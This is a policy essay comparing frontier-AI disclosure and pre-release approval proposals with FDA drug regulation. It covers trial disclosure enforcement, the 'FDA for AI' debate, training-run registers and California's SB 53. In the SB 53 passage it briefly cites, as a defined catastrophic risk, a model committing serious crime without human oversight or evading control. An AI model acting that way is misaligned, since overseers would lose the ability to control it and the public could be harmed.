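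Requiring developers to disclose what they know can affect what they choose to find out. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) proved that a seller will leave a product untested only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller who hasn't run any tests can't prove it. Buyers suspect the seller is hiding bad results, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, buyers can presume that a silent seller has no results, and they have less reason to assume the worst.

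Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI developers might limit safety tests for the same reason. A duty to disclose results could therefore keep developers from learning facts they would otherwise have discovered and hidden. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results, though officials would then have to judge whether a developer had made a real effort to test.

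### When honesty pays

Suppose the law does require a report, and a developer is considering a false one. Let *G* be what the company gains by concealing the truth, *p* the probability that the regulator finds out, and *F* the penalty. An honest company neither gains *G* nor risks *F*. A dishonest one gains *G* and on average loses *p* times *F*. If the company cares only about its average profit, honesty pays when

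*p* × *F* > *G*.

If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $100,000. A company profits from concealment whenever it gains more than that. A frontier developer could plausibly gain far more by avoiding a launch delay or by keeping information from competitors for a few weeks.

If the gain were $10 million, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million at the same rate of detection. More inspections would not make a $1 million penalty large enough, because even a company that was certain to be caught would lose only a tenth of what it gained. Confiscating the gain as well makes little difference while detection is rare, because the company still keeps its gain nine times out of ten. With confiscation and a $1 million penalty, honesty is more profitable only if the gain is below about $111,000.

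A 10% chance of detection may also be too high. Officials have to examine the right model, notice that the report is wrong and prove it. If they have a 50% chance of success at each of the first two steps and a 40% chance at the last, the overall chance is 10%. Vague rules about material changes make proof especially difficult, because the company can argue that it had judged a change to be minor.

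Kwon and Casper mention several ways to make penalties more serious: fines that rise with a company's revenue, limits on its public releases until it shows that its internal systems comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent those systems. They add that all of these depend on detection. Developers may also misreport by accident, as Kolt and colleagues point out. A company that doesn't know its report is wrong can't weigh the gain from concealment against the penalty, so the threat of a penalty can at most make it check its work more carefully.

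One reply to this arithmetic is that a dishonest developer risks more than a fine. Customers may leave, injured people may sue, and employees may speak out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who explain how they use their models internally can earn more trust than those who disclose nothing, and can reassure their own boards and safety teams. If exposure would cost a company $200 million in lost business and damages on top of the $1 million penalty, a 10% chance of exposure would have an expected cost of $20.1 million, which is more than a $10 million gain.

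Employees also make detection more likely. Suppose 50 people know that a report is false, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is roughly 40%.

This reply is fairly convincing for a flat lie that many employees would recognize, such as denying that a finished model exists. It is much weaker for a selective or carefully worded report, which may break no law and which most customers will never read. Liability can also encourage silence, because a company that discloses a danger may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from reporting.

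Employees also do not decide independently of one another whether to report a problem. They have the same employer, often own shares in it, and may all be afraid of losing their jobs. Kwon and Casper add that an employee has to recognize the problem, understand why a regulator would care, and accept a risk to their career even where the law protects them. Kwon and Casper still consider legal protections essential, because employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

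## What a medicines regulator knows before a drug is sold

In the United States, a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives an experimental drug to anyone, so the agency doesn't need a whistleblower to learn that the drug exists. The company then sends the FDA evidence for years before the first sale. The public sees much less, and usually later. Companies need the FDA's permission to test and sell drugs, so they give it their data, which they share in confidence. The public relies mostly on a separate disclosure law, which many companies and researchers break and the FDA has barely enforced.

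### Before the first human dose

Drug development begins with laboratory and animal work, which the FDA usually knows nothing about. A company can make thousands of compounds, test the promising ones on rats and discard most of them without telling anyone. When it has a compound it wants to test in people, it can ask the FDA for advice. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) describes a single, non-binding meeting that has to cover the animal results, the planned trial and the manufacturing. On average, more than a year then passes before the company applies to start human testing, according to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* (2026).

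That application, called an investigational new drug application (IND), contains the animal results, details of how the company makes the drug, and the protocol, or detailed plan for the trial. US law generally bars companies from shipping unapproved drugs, so without an exemption a company couldn't send its drug to the doctors running the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an IND provides that exemption once it is in effect.

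An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency allows an earlier start or imposes a clinical hold, an order that blocks or stops a trial. Until the IND takes effect, nobody may give the drug to a human subject, according to the code's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*. The time pressure is on the agency, because the trial can go ahead if the FDA does not respond within 30 days. When explaining the agency's procedures for imposing holds, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* cites how little time reviewers have.

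Companies are so afraid of holds that they routinely submit more data than the FDA needs, which the agency considers a problem because preparing the extra data delays trials. In June 2026 it clarified how much manufacturing information it needs before a first human trial. This could save companies 6 to 12 months, according to FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026). In September, FDA (2026) announced a pilot in which its staff will review parts of an application as they become ready, though the 30-day review period remains.

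The public generally can't see any of this. The FDA won't confirm that an IND exists unless the company has already acknowledged it. Drug companies test some drugs in humans without telling the public, just as AI companies use some undisclosed models internally, but the FDA knows about the drugs.

In the European Union, a company or research institution applies through a shared online system to the national regulators of the countries where it wants to run the trial. It normally has to wait for a decision, whereas an American trial can start after 30 days if the regulator doesn't object. The median wait was 118 days in early 2026, according to a summary of official figures by the consultancy Zamann Pharma (2026). The European and American waits aren't directly comparable, because the European procedure includes ethical review, which American hospitals and universities handle separately.

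### Trials and the marketing application

Human testing normally has three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and learn how the body absorbs it. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients and give early evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 trials can involve several thousand patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

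The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) has to send the FDA each new protocol before starting the trial and report significant changes. Sponsors and agency staff also agree on endpoints, the measurements used to judge whether the drug works. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI regulation, gives the example of measuring tumor shrinkage in place of remission, which takes longer to observe. Because the FDA knows the endpoint in advance, a sponsor can't easily hide a failed trial by switching to a measurement that came out well.

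If a patient has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. Sponsors also file annual reports on the progress of their trials. The sponsor first judges whether the drug may have caused a reaction, so it has some discretion, as AI developers do when they decide which changes to a model are material. But the FDA has the protocol and knows roughly how many people have taken the drug, so it can tell whether three liver injuries occurred among 30 patients or among 3,000. An official who hears about an accident with an undisclosed AI model usually has no such baseline.

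After the trials, the company files a marketing application, in which it must include all its studies of the drug's safety and efficacy, as Begley explains in *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*. The FDA normally also receives the data on individual patients, so its statisticians can repeat the company's calculations and try others. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses.

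FDA inspectors visit some of the trial sites and compare the data in the application with the original patient records. If a company reported that a patient's blood pressure fell, the clinic's chart should show the same readings. Inspectors see only a sample of trial sites, so they can miss fraud or sloppy work, but companies don't choose the sample. Inspectors also check factories.

The evidence may still be thin. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) cataloged 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. The number of studies supporting an approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. An agency that has every detail of a single trial can still be unsure whether a second would have had the same result.

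### Monitoring after approval

Even a large trial will probably miss a rare side effect. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among 3,000 trial patients is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

In the other 74% of cases, nobody knows about the side effect yet, so the company isn't hiding anything. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm from doctors and companies after approval, and searches electronic health records for patterns. It can also require further studies, which it relies on especially when it has given accelerated approval based on early evidence.

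Its record with those studies is disputed. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many were behind schedule or overdue. A study covered in RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* found in July 2026 that companies had completed the work for nearly nine in ten drugs approved with such obligations, and had published most of the results. Both findings may be right, since a company can finish a study years late, but a late study of a side effect doesn't help patients who took the drug in the meantime.

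The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale. Before approval, the FDA can keep a drug off the market by withholding permission. After approval, it can still seek a recall, but by then the company is earning money from the drug and doctors are prescribing it.

### Why companies give the FDA their evidence

Companies send the FDA so much information mainly because they can't sell a drug without it. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks a convincing trial without proving that the company has done anything wrong. Reviewers are bound to notice if necessary evidence is missing, and the company can then lose all of the drug's sales.

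INDs also remove much of the uncertainty that, in Dye's analysis, lets managers with bad news stay silent. The FDA receives the protocol for each trial under the IND before the trial begins, so it knows which trials to ask about. If a sponsor ran five trials and submitted only three, the reviewers could reasonably assume the worst about the other two, as Milgrom's decision-maker does.

A company that deceived the FDA about one drug would still need the agency's approval for its next one. The AI Now Institute counts this power to refuse future products among the FDA's strongest deterrents.

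Withholding permission gets companies to submit evidence, but it does less to ensure that the evidence is true. A company with a disappointing drug has a lot to gain by making the results look better, especially when approval is valuable, so the FDA needs patient-level data and inspections. It also has much less leverage over a company that has given up on a drug. The company must still send safety reports from trials under an IND, but it will never file a marketing application, so the FDA has no approval to withhold.

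### What reaches the public

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the evidence available to a regulator with the evidence available to an ordinary doctor. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical literature for the same trials. They found no publication for 31% of them.

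The FDA considered 38 antidepressant trials positive and 36 negative or questionable, according to Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published*. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative or questionable.

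A doctor who read every published article would therefore have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA's files contained 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. On average, the published articles made the drugs look about 32% more effective than the full set of trials did.

When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each antidepressant, including the unpublished ones, every drug still beat a placebo. They didn't know whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them, as Medical Xpress' *Selective reporting of antidepressant trials exaggerates drug effectiveness* (2008) reported. The FDA had fairly complete evidence all along, but that did little to help doctors who relied on journals. Nobody could have made the comparison if the agency had not kept its own record of the trials.

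Most of those trials were too old to be covered by the law that now requires public disclosure, the FDA Amendments Act, which Congress passed in 2007. The Act effectively came into force for trials due to report after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*. The study of those trials therefore shows how selective the public record was before the law, but doesn't measure how well the law works.

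The Act requires sponsors to register most trials beyond phase 1 on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Each entry describes the drug, the trial's design and the main outcomes researchers will measure. The public can therefore learn of a large trial years before the drug goes on sale, which is more than it can usually learn about a frontier model in training. Phase 1 trials are exempt, so the first human tests of a drug may never appear on the site.

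The sponsor generally has to post the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. A company seeking approval can certify that it needs more time, so the public may have to wait for results that the FDA is already studying.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results or had not cleared quality control. Its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the law. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results.

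Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who advise drug companies, offer a more mundane explanation in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. In their experience, sponsors mostly miss the deadline because staff leave, nobody is clearly responsible, or the original company no longer exists. Lawyers for the industry have a reason to say this, but it is plausible, especially since some of the trials were publicly funded and their sponsors had no share price to protect. The 29.6% figure can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show whether the missing results are worse than the posted ones. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the antidepressant comparison for these trials.

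### The record of fines

The FDA begins enforcement by sending the sponsor a pre-notice asking it to fix the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to comply before it risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day. A company that ignored a notice for a year could in theory owe about $3.4 million.

In practice, it would probably have paid nothing. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found no fines on the agency's website for the previous five years. The campaign group UAEM had reported earlier that the agency had never imposed one. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026, and only eight formal notices since 2021. The March mailing covered about 13 trials for every pre-notice sent in that whole period. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters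 to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (2026).

Formal notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. UAEM considers them highly successful at getting sponsors to comply. The table in FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists response letters in six of the eight cases, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice, and it lists no fines. The agency could probably improve compliance a good deal just by sending more notices. Each one takes staff time, though, because officials must first review the trial and determine that the sponsor has broken the law.

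Roughly 70% of the covered studies did have results, though hardly any sponsors would have reported them if they cared only about expected fines. Universities may fear losing federal grants, companies may want to look respectable, and many researchers presumably just follow the rules. A disclosure law with weak enforcement can still produce a lot of disclosure. But the sponsors with the most to hide, whose results the public most needs, are probably overrepresented among those that don't comply.

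### Europe's register and the FDA's rejection letters

European law sets stricter requirements. Sponsors of phase 2 to 4 trials (phase 4 trials take place after approval) must post a scientific summary of the results and another for lay readers. But fewer than half of the trials due to report had fully complied on time, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Some sponsors posted nothing, while others blacked out the data or uploaded summaries without participant numbers or main results. The European figure isn't directly comparable with the FDA's 29.6%, because the FDA counted only studies with no results, whereas a European trial could count as noncompliant just for lacking a lay summary.

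The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the register, but each member state has to enforce the rules, as Clinical Trials Arena's *EU's Clinical Trials Regulation comes into full force* explains. An earlier survey, described in RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, covered seven countries where reporting trial results was a legal duty. Three had not yet set a penalty. Belgium's maximum fine was €250,000, but most of the others had maximums of €25,000 to €50,000, which is very little for a large drug company.

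Outside pressure has had some effect. In June 2026, Health Action International (2026) and other health groups asked the EMA's management board to take up the missing results. In their reply, the EMA and national regulators promised a campaign to remind sponsors of their duties. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the agency announced a range of measures in July and had begun to carry out some of them by November. The groups could make a strong case because the register was public and researchers could count the missing results.

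The EMA has also published companies' clinical reports after deciding on their applications, though with interruptions, and the FDA usually publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves. Until recently the FDA was much more secretive about rejections. It explains each one to the company in a complete response letter, which it usually published only if it later approved the drug. Investors and patients had to rely on the company's announcement. According to MedPath's *FDA Publishes Over 200 Drug Rejection Letters in Historic Transparency Initiative*, an FDA analysis from 2015 found that companies left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns when they announced rejections.

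The FDA published more than 200 of these letters in July 2025. In September it released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters promptly. RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* cites an attorney who worried that prompt publication might violate the agency's own disclosure rules. Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response* described continuing legal and practical obstacles in October 2026.

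### What the FDA doesn't know

The FDA has no list of the compounds in companies' laboratories. If a compound poisons the test animals, the company can drop it without telling the FDA, even if another company is about to try something similar. The FDA also may not know about a very promising compound that a company hasn't yet decided to test in people. This gap is tolerable because a compound that stays in the laboratory is unlikely to hurt the public, and the company has to file an investigational new drug application (IND) before giving it to American patients.

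A company can avoid even this by starting its trials abroad. A trial that takes place entirely in Australia or China doesn't necessarily need an IND, and the FDA says that early trials can take nine months in China but up to two years in the United States. If the company later seeks American approval, it will have to submit the foreign results. Until then, the FDA may know only what has been in the news. The agency warns that it is less able to oversee safety as trials move overseas.

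The FDA also doesn't know a company's commercial plans. It doesn't set drug prices, and companies needn't tell the agency which projects they will fund next year. A company can abandon an effective drug because the market is too small or a competitor launched first. The FDA knows that a drug can't legally go on general sale without its approval, which is more than an AI regulator usually knows about a model, but the company decides whether and when to launch an approved drug.

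## Whether drug-style approval could work for AI

No American law requires a developer to get permission before selling a frontier model, so officials lack the power that makes drug companies hand over their data. Since at least 2017, people have proposed an "FDA for AI" to give them that power. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends pre-market approval for large general-purpose models, so a developer couldn't release one until an authority had judged the evidence on it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) came out of a meeting of doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials, many of whom concluded that AI doesn't need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form".

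### The case for an approval gate

Requiring approval before release can produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A developer that doesn't need approval has little reason to pay for a careful study of whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, especially if the answer might be embarrassing. A duty to publish results can even discourage testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite showed. When approval is required, avoiding tests doesn't help the developer, because an untested model stays off the market.

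Requiring approval before release would also shift the burden of proof to companies. The AI Now Institute points out that journalists, researchers and whistleblowers currently do much of the work of showing that an AI system has caused harm, often too late to repair it. The largest technology companies can treat the resulting fines as a routine expense. If they needed approval, they would have to convince officials before releasing a system, and unresolved doubts would count against them.

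The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that the FDA deals with companies throughout development, so its staff learn from each product they review. AI regulators could likewise hear about large training runs while companies were still planning them. Javorsky argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that a company that spends two extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but would lose far fewer if the law made the rival run them too.

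The Ada Lovelace Institute would give regulators the power to:

- require notice of large training runs before they start;
- require documentation of models and their training data, with tests of capabilities and a risk assessment;
- refuse a model's release, and require a further approval for some high-risk uses;
- require outside audits before approval;
- inspect developers and order them to produce new evidence;
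- collect reports of incidents, including near misses;
- make companies restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model;
- charge large developers fees to help pay for the regulator.

The AI Now Institute describes other federal powers that an AI agency might borrow. The agency could issue subpoenas, exchange confidential information with other agencies, block imports, and ban people from the industry for falsifying records. Most of these powers don't depend on approval, since a regulator could inspect a developer without licensing anything. The approval requirement matters because it gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with the regulator's other demands.

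### Differences that change the design

An approved drug remains the same molecule, whereas AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. The FDA already lets a company that alters an approved drug file a supplement instead of restarting the approval process, and it lets makers of some medical software describe planned changes in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that AI developers do the same, and that significant changes trigger new tests.

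The FDA can clear some medical devices because they resemble devices already on the market, and reviews of this route have found that successive generations drift from the use the agency originally approved. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it compared each version of a model only with the previous one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator would also have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, because nobody can recall the copies.

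Drugs and AI also differ in whom they harm. A patient usually bears a drug's risks, receives its benefits and has agreed to take it. The AI Now Institute emphasizes that the user of an AI system is often not the person it affects, as when an employer uses one to screen job applicants. The victim of a cyberattack may have no connection to the developer. A small trial therefore can't contain the risk as a drug trial does, because one of 50 willing testers might hack a hospital that never agreed to take part. Regulators would also receive fewer useful reports of harm. Doctors know which drugs their patients take, but Hugging Face could not tell whose models had broken into its systems. Still, harm to third parties strengthens the case for some kind of approval, because customers have little reason to avoid a product that mainly endangers other people.

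Timing is a serious but probably solvable problem. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". The comparison is unfair because most of a drug's 10 to 15 years is spent on research and trials. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) puts the FDA's review of a marketing application at 6 to 10 months. Even that would take up 40% to 100% of a model's useful life. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if open-weight developers faced no such delay, a closed model could come out of a six-month review behind models that anyone can download.

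The FDA's 30-day review before human trials is a better precedent. Officials could review an AI model during the weeks its developer already spends preparing it for release, but they would need enough staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models under voluntary agreements, had about 30 employees in May 2026, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. The FDA had about 18,000 in 2022, though it also regulates food and cosmetics, and only a few companies train frontier models.

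### Differences that defeat a direct copy

The FDA approves a drug for a stated medical use, so its reviewers can ask whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults and weigh that benefit against the side effects. They would have no comparable question to ask about a model that writes code, answers medical questions and plans vacations. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA methods suit finished applications best and may run into intractable problems when applied to the underlying models. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to a whole system.

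The Ada Lovelace Institute would divide the work between a central regulator, which would examine dangers a model poses in every use, and existing agencies, which would approve particular uses. If a power company wanted to use a model to help run the grid, the energy regulator could rely on the general approval and examine only that use. This is sensible, but the central regulator would no longer be doing what the FDA does. It could check whether a model has certain dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but it couldn't certify the model as safe and effective in general.

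The tests are a bigger obstacle. Once the FDA and a drug company have agreed on a trial's endpoints, statistics tell them roughly how much the trial could have missed. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so reviewers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. This works because future patients will resemble those in the trial. Now suppose testers ask a model 3,000 times for help with a nerve agent and fail every time. Officials can conclude much less, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. They keep trying until one works, and then they can share it.

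Salvador writes that two of the main challenges for AI approval are writing a complete list of safety requirements and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. Anthropic relied on a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, which illustrates the difficulty. An FDA reviewer would presumably reject a survey like that in place of a trial, but an AI regulator might have no better evidence to request.

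The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with lighter approval requirements, covering openness and exploratory tests, and adding firm thresholds as standards develop. That seems right, but lighter requirements can't provide the proof of safety that people usually have in mind when they compare AI with drugs. Better tests could eventually provide it.

The last difference is when the danger begins, which for a drug is when people start taking it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recognizes that the risks of AI models are more spread out, but the main approval gate it proposes would still come just before wide release. That gate might never have applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally but never put on general sale.

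Salvador proposes requiring approval earlier, under a system modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computation would need authorization before training. It would have to submit a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities would develop, and proof of its security measures. During training, officials would specify the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. Officials would check the results before approving release, and could attach conditions. Requiring approval before training would also help against theft, since a thief who copies the weights of a finished but unreleased model gets nearly everything the developer paid for. Nuclear power is a closer precedent than medicine, because the owner of an American reactor needs permission both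 to build it and to run it.

But an early gate gives the regulator less leverage. A drug company can't make much money by giving an unapproved drug to its own employees, whereas a developer can profit from an unapproved model by having it write code or help design the next one. A regulator that controlled only sales would have no leverage over a developer willing to forgo them. Salvador calls unsanctioned internal use a major challenge.

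### The 2026 dispute

In May 2026, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, drug-style approval for AI briefly seemed to have support in the White House. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which AI models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, partly walked this back, promising to empower innovators rather than bureaucracy. On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. A draft from May had contained the same disclaimer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

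After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models ten days later, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the government's approach a "licensing system in disguise" that was in some ways worse than an FDA for AI. Cato considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but argues that under a formal regime the government would at least have to give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. Cato says the government instead relied on verbal evidence, and nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted. Cato wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a statute.

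Cato is persuasive about the missing standards and appeals. Its prediction that companies will face retaliation for refusing the voluntary tests is less convincing. By Cato's own account, Anthropic had cooperated with government testers and believed they had assured it that the model was safe, which suggests that cooperation gave a company little protection. The government may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers, but it could still publish its procedures and the kinds of danger that justify a restriction.

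### Objections to a formal regime

Opponents worry most that requiring approval would slow innovation. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials tend to be too cautious because they get blamed when an approved drug kills people, but rarely when a delayed one would have saved them. Delaying a general-purpose model could hold up progress in many fields at once. In smaller countries, a developer might also leave the market rather than comply, a concern *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises for the United Kingdom.

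Supporters can point to thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because the company's evidence was inadequate, and so spared the United States most of the birth defects that followed its use elsewhere. Whether caution pays depends on the numbers. Suppose a review delays a model by *d* weeks, at a cost of *B* a week in lost benefits. Let *p* be the chance that the model would otherwise cause a disaster costing *H*, and *q* the chance that the review would prevent it. The review is worthwhile if

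*p* × *q* × *H* > *d* × *B*.

If a four-week delay costs $1 billion a week, the chance of disaster is 1%, and the review has a 50% chance of preventing it, the disaster would have to cost more than $800 billion for the review to be worth the delay. If poor tests cut the chance of prevention to 5%, the figure would be $8 trillion. Nobody knows the true values, but under this formula approval is hard to justify without good tests. The threshold is lower than it might otherwise be because *d* counts only delay beyond what the developer would have chosen anyway.

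Approval could also entrench the largest companies. Clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, and small drug companies often depend on big ones to pay for them. Thierer and Chilson (2023) argue in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* that leading AI companies would help write the rules and could use them to burden their rivals. A regulator could spare small firms much of the direct cost by covering only models trained with enormous amounts of computation, which start-ups can't afford. But big companies could still influence the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and an AI regulator might also have to rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to test those companies' products. Congress could pay for the regulator's staff and computers, but officials would still need expertise concentrated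 in the industry.

Free speech is a particular concern in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, or rules that block speech before it happens. In the 1990s, a federal district court sided with an academic who challenged a requirement to get a license before publishing encryption software, though the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if the amendment does cover models, they expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. They are much less confident that courts would allow AI research to be made secret, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

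The executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release, for reasons Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to stretch an old law to cover it. In 2022 the Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. These decisions are a good argument against creating an FDA for AI by presidential order, but Congress could grant the authority in an explicit statute. Mark and Scher warn that the agency might still be too slow, because the ordinary procedures for making federal rules weren't designed for a technology that changes this quickly.

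### A register of large training runs

Regulators could borrow a smaller measure and keep a list of large training runs, which developers would have to report before starting. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends such advance notice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats it as a first step, to which governments could later add risk assessments and perhaps permission for each run. The United States came close to this with a 2023 executive order that required reports from developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. No model then in use had reached that threshold, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

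With a register, officials would know that a run was planned, who was responsible, roughly how large it was and when it should finish. A developer could no longer keep a large new model secret from the government by saying nothing. Officials could have asked Anthropic about Mythos Preview before its staff started using it. They could also compare the number of large runs with later safety reports, as the FDA can for trials.

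The register would reveal much less about what the model could do, since even the developer doesn't know that before training. It also wouldn't show how staff later used the model or whether the company would release it. Some important improvements would never appear in the register, because developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers questions. Thresholds would also go out of date as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take a quarter of that after two years, and a developer could train it without registering.

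Companies might also fail to register a run. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes tracking advanced chips by their serial numbers, so that officials could look for large clusters whose owners had reported nothing. Officials would still need to find out what the chips were being used for, and to penalize companies that didn't report. The FDA's weak enforcement of its trial disclosure law suggests that a register alone wouldn't be enough.

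A public register would let researchers look for missing results, as they do with clinical trials. But competitors could also see who was about to train a very large model, and they might speed up in response. A confidential register would avoid this, but outsiders would have to rely on the regulator. One compromise would be to publish each entry after a year. The public would usually have heard about a successful commercial model by then, but the entry might be the first evidence of a model that a company had kept to itself.

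## Reporting laws that reach unreleased models

A reporting law requires developers to disclose information but doesn't make them wait for permission. The first American rule of this kind for frontier models was in an October 2023 executive order. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe any training they had planned or started, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. In 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

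The reporting duty began with training rather than release, so officials would have heard about any model above the threshold before the company's staff could use it. State legislatures have since passed laws that apply at a later stage and require less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer can therefore come under the law before its model is finished. But most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

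This revenue test indirectly makes release matter again, because companies earn most of their revenue from products. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, presumably earns very little, so it probably doesn't have to send California any risk summaries, however advanced its models are. If it has passed the computing threshold, it must report serious incidents, but the state couldn't fine it for failing to.

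A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The developer must also publish a report on each new model when it gives a third party access, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its system card came out, so the report may have been due earlier, depending on why they had access.

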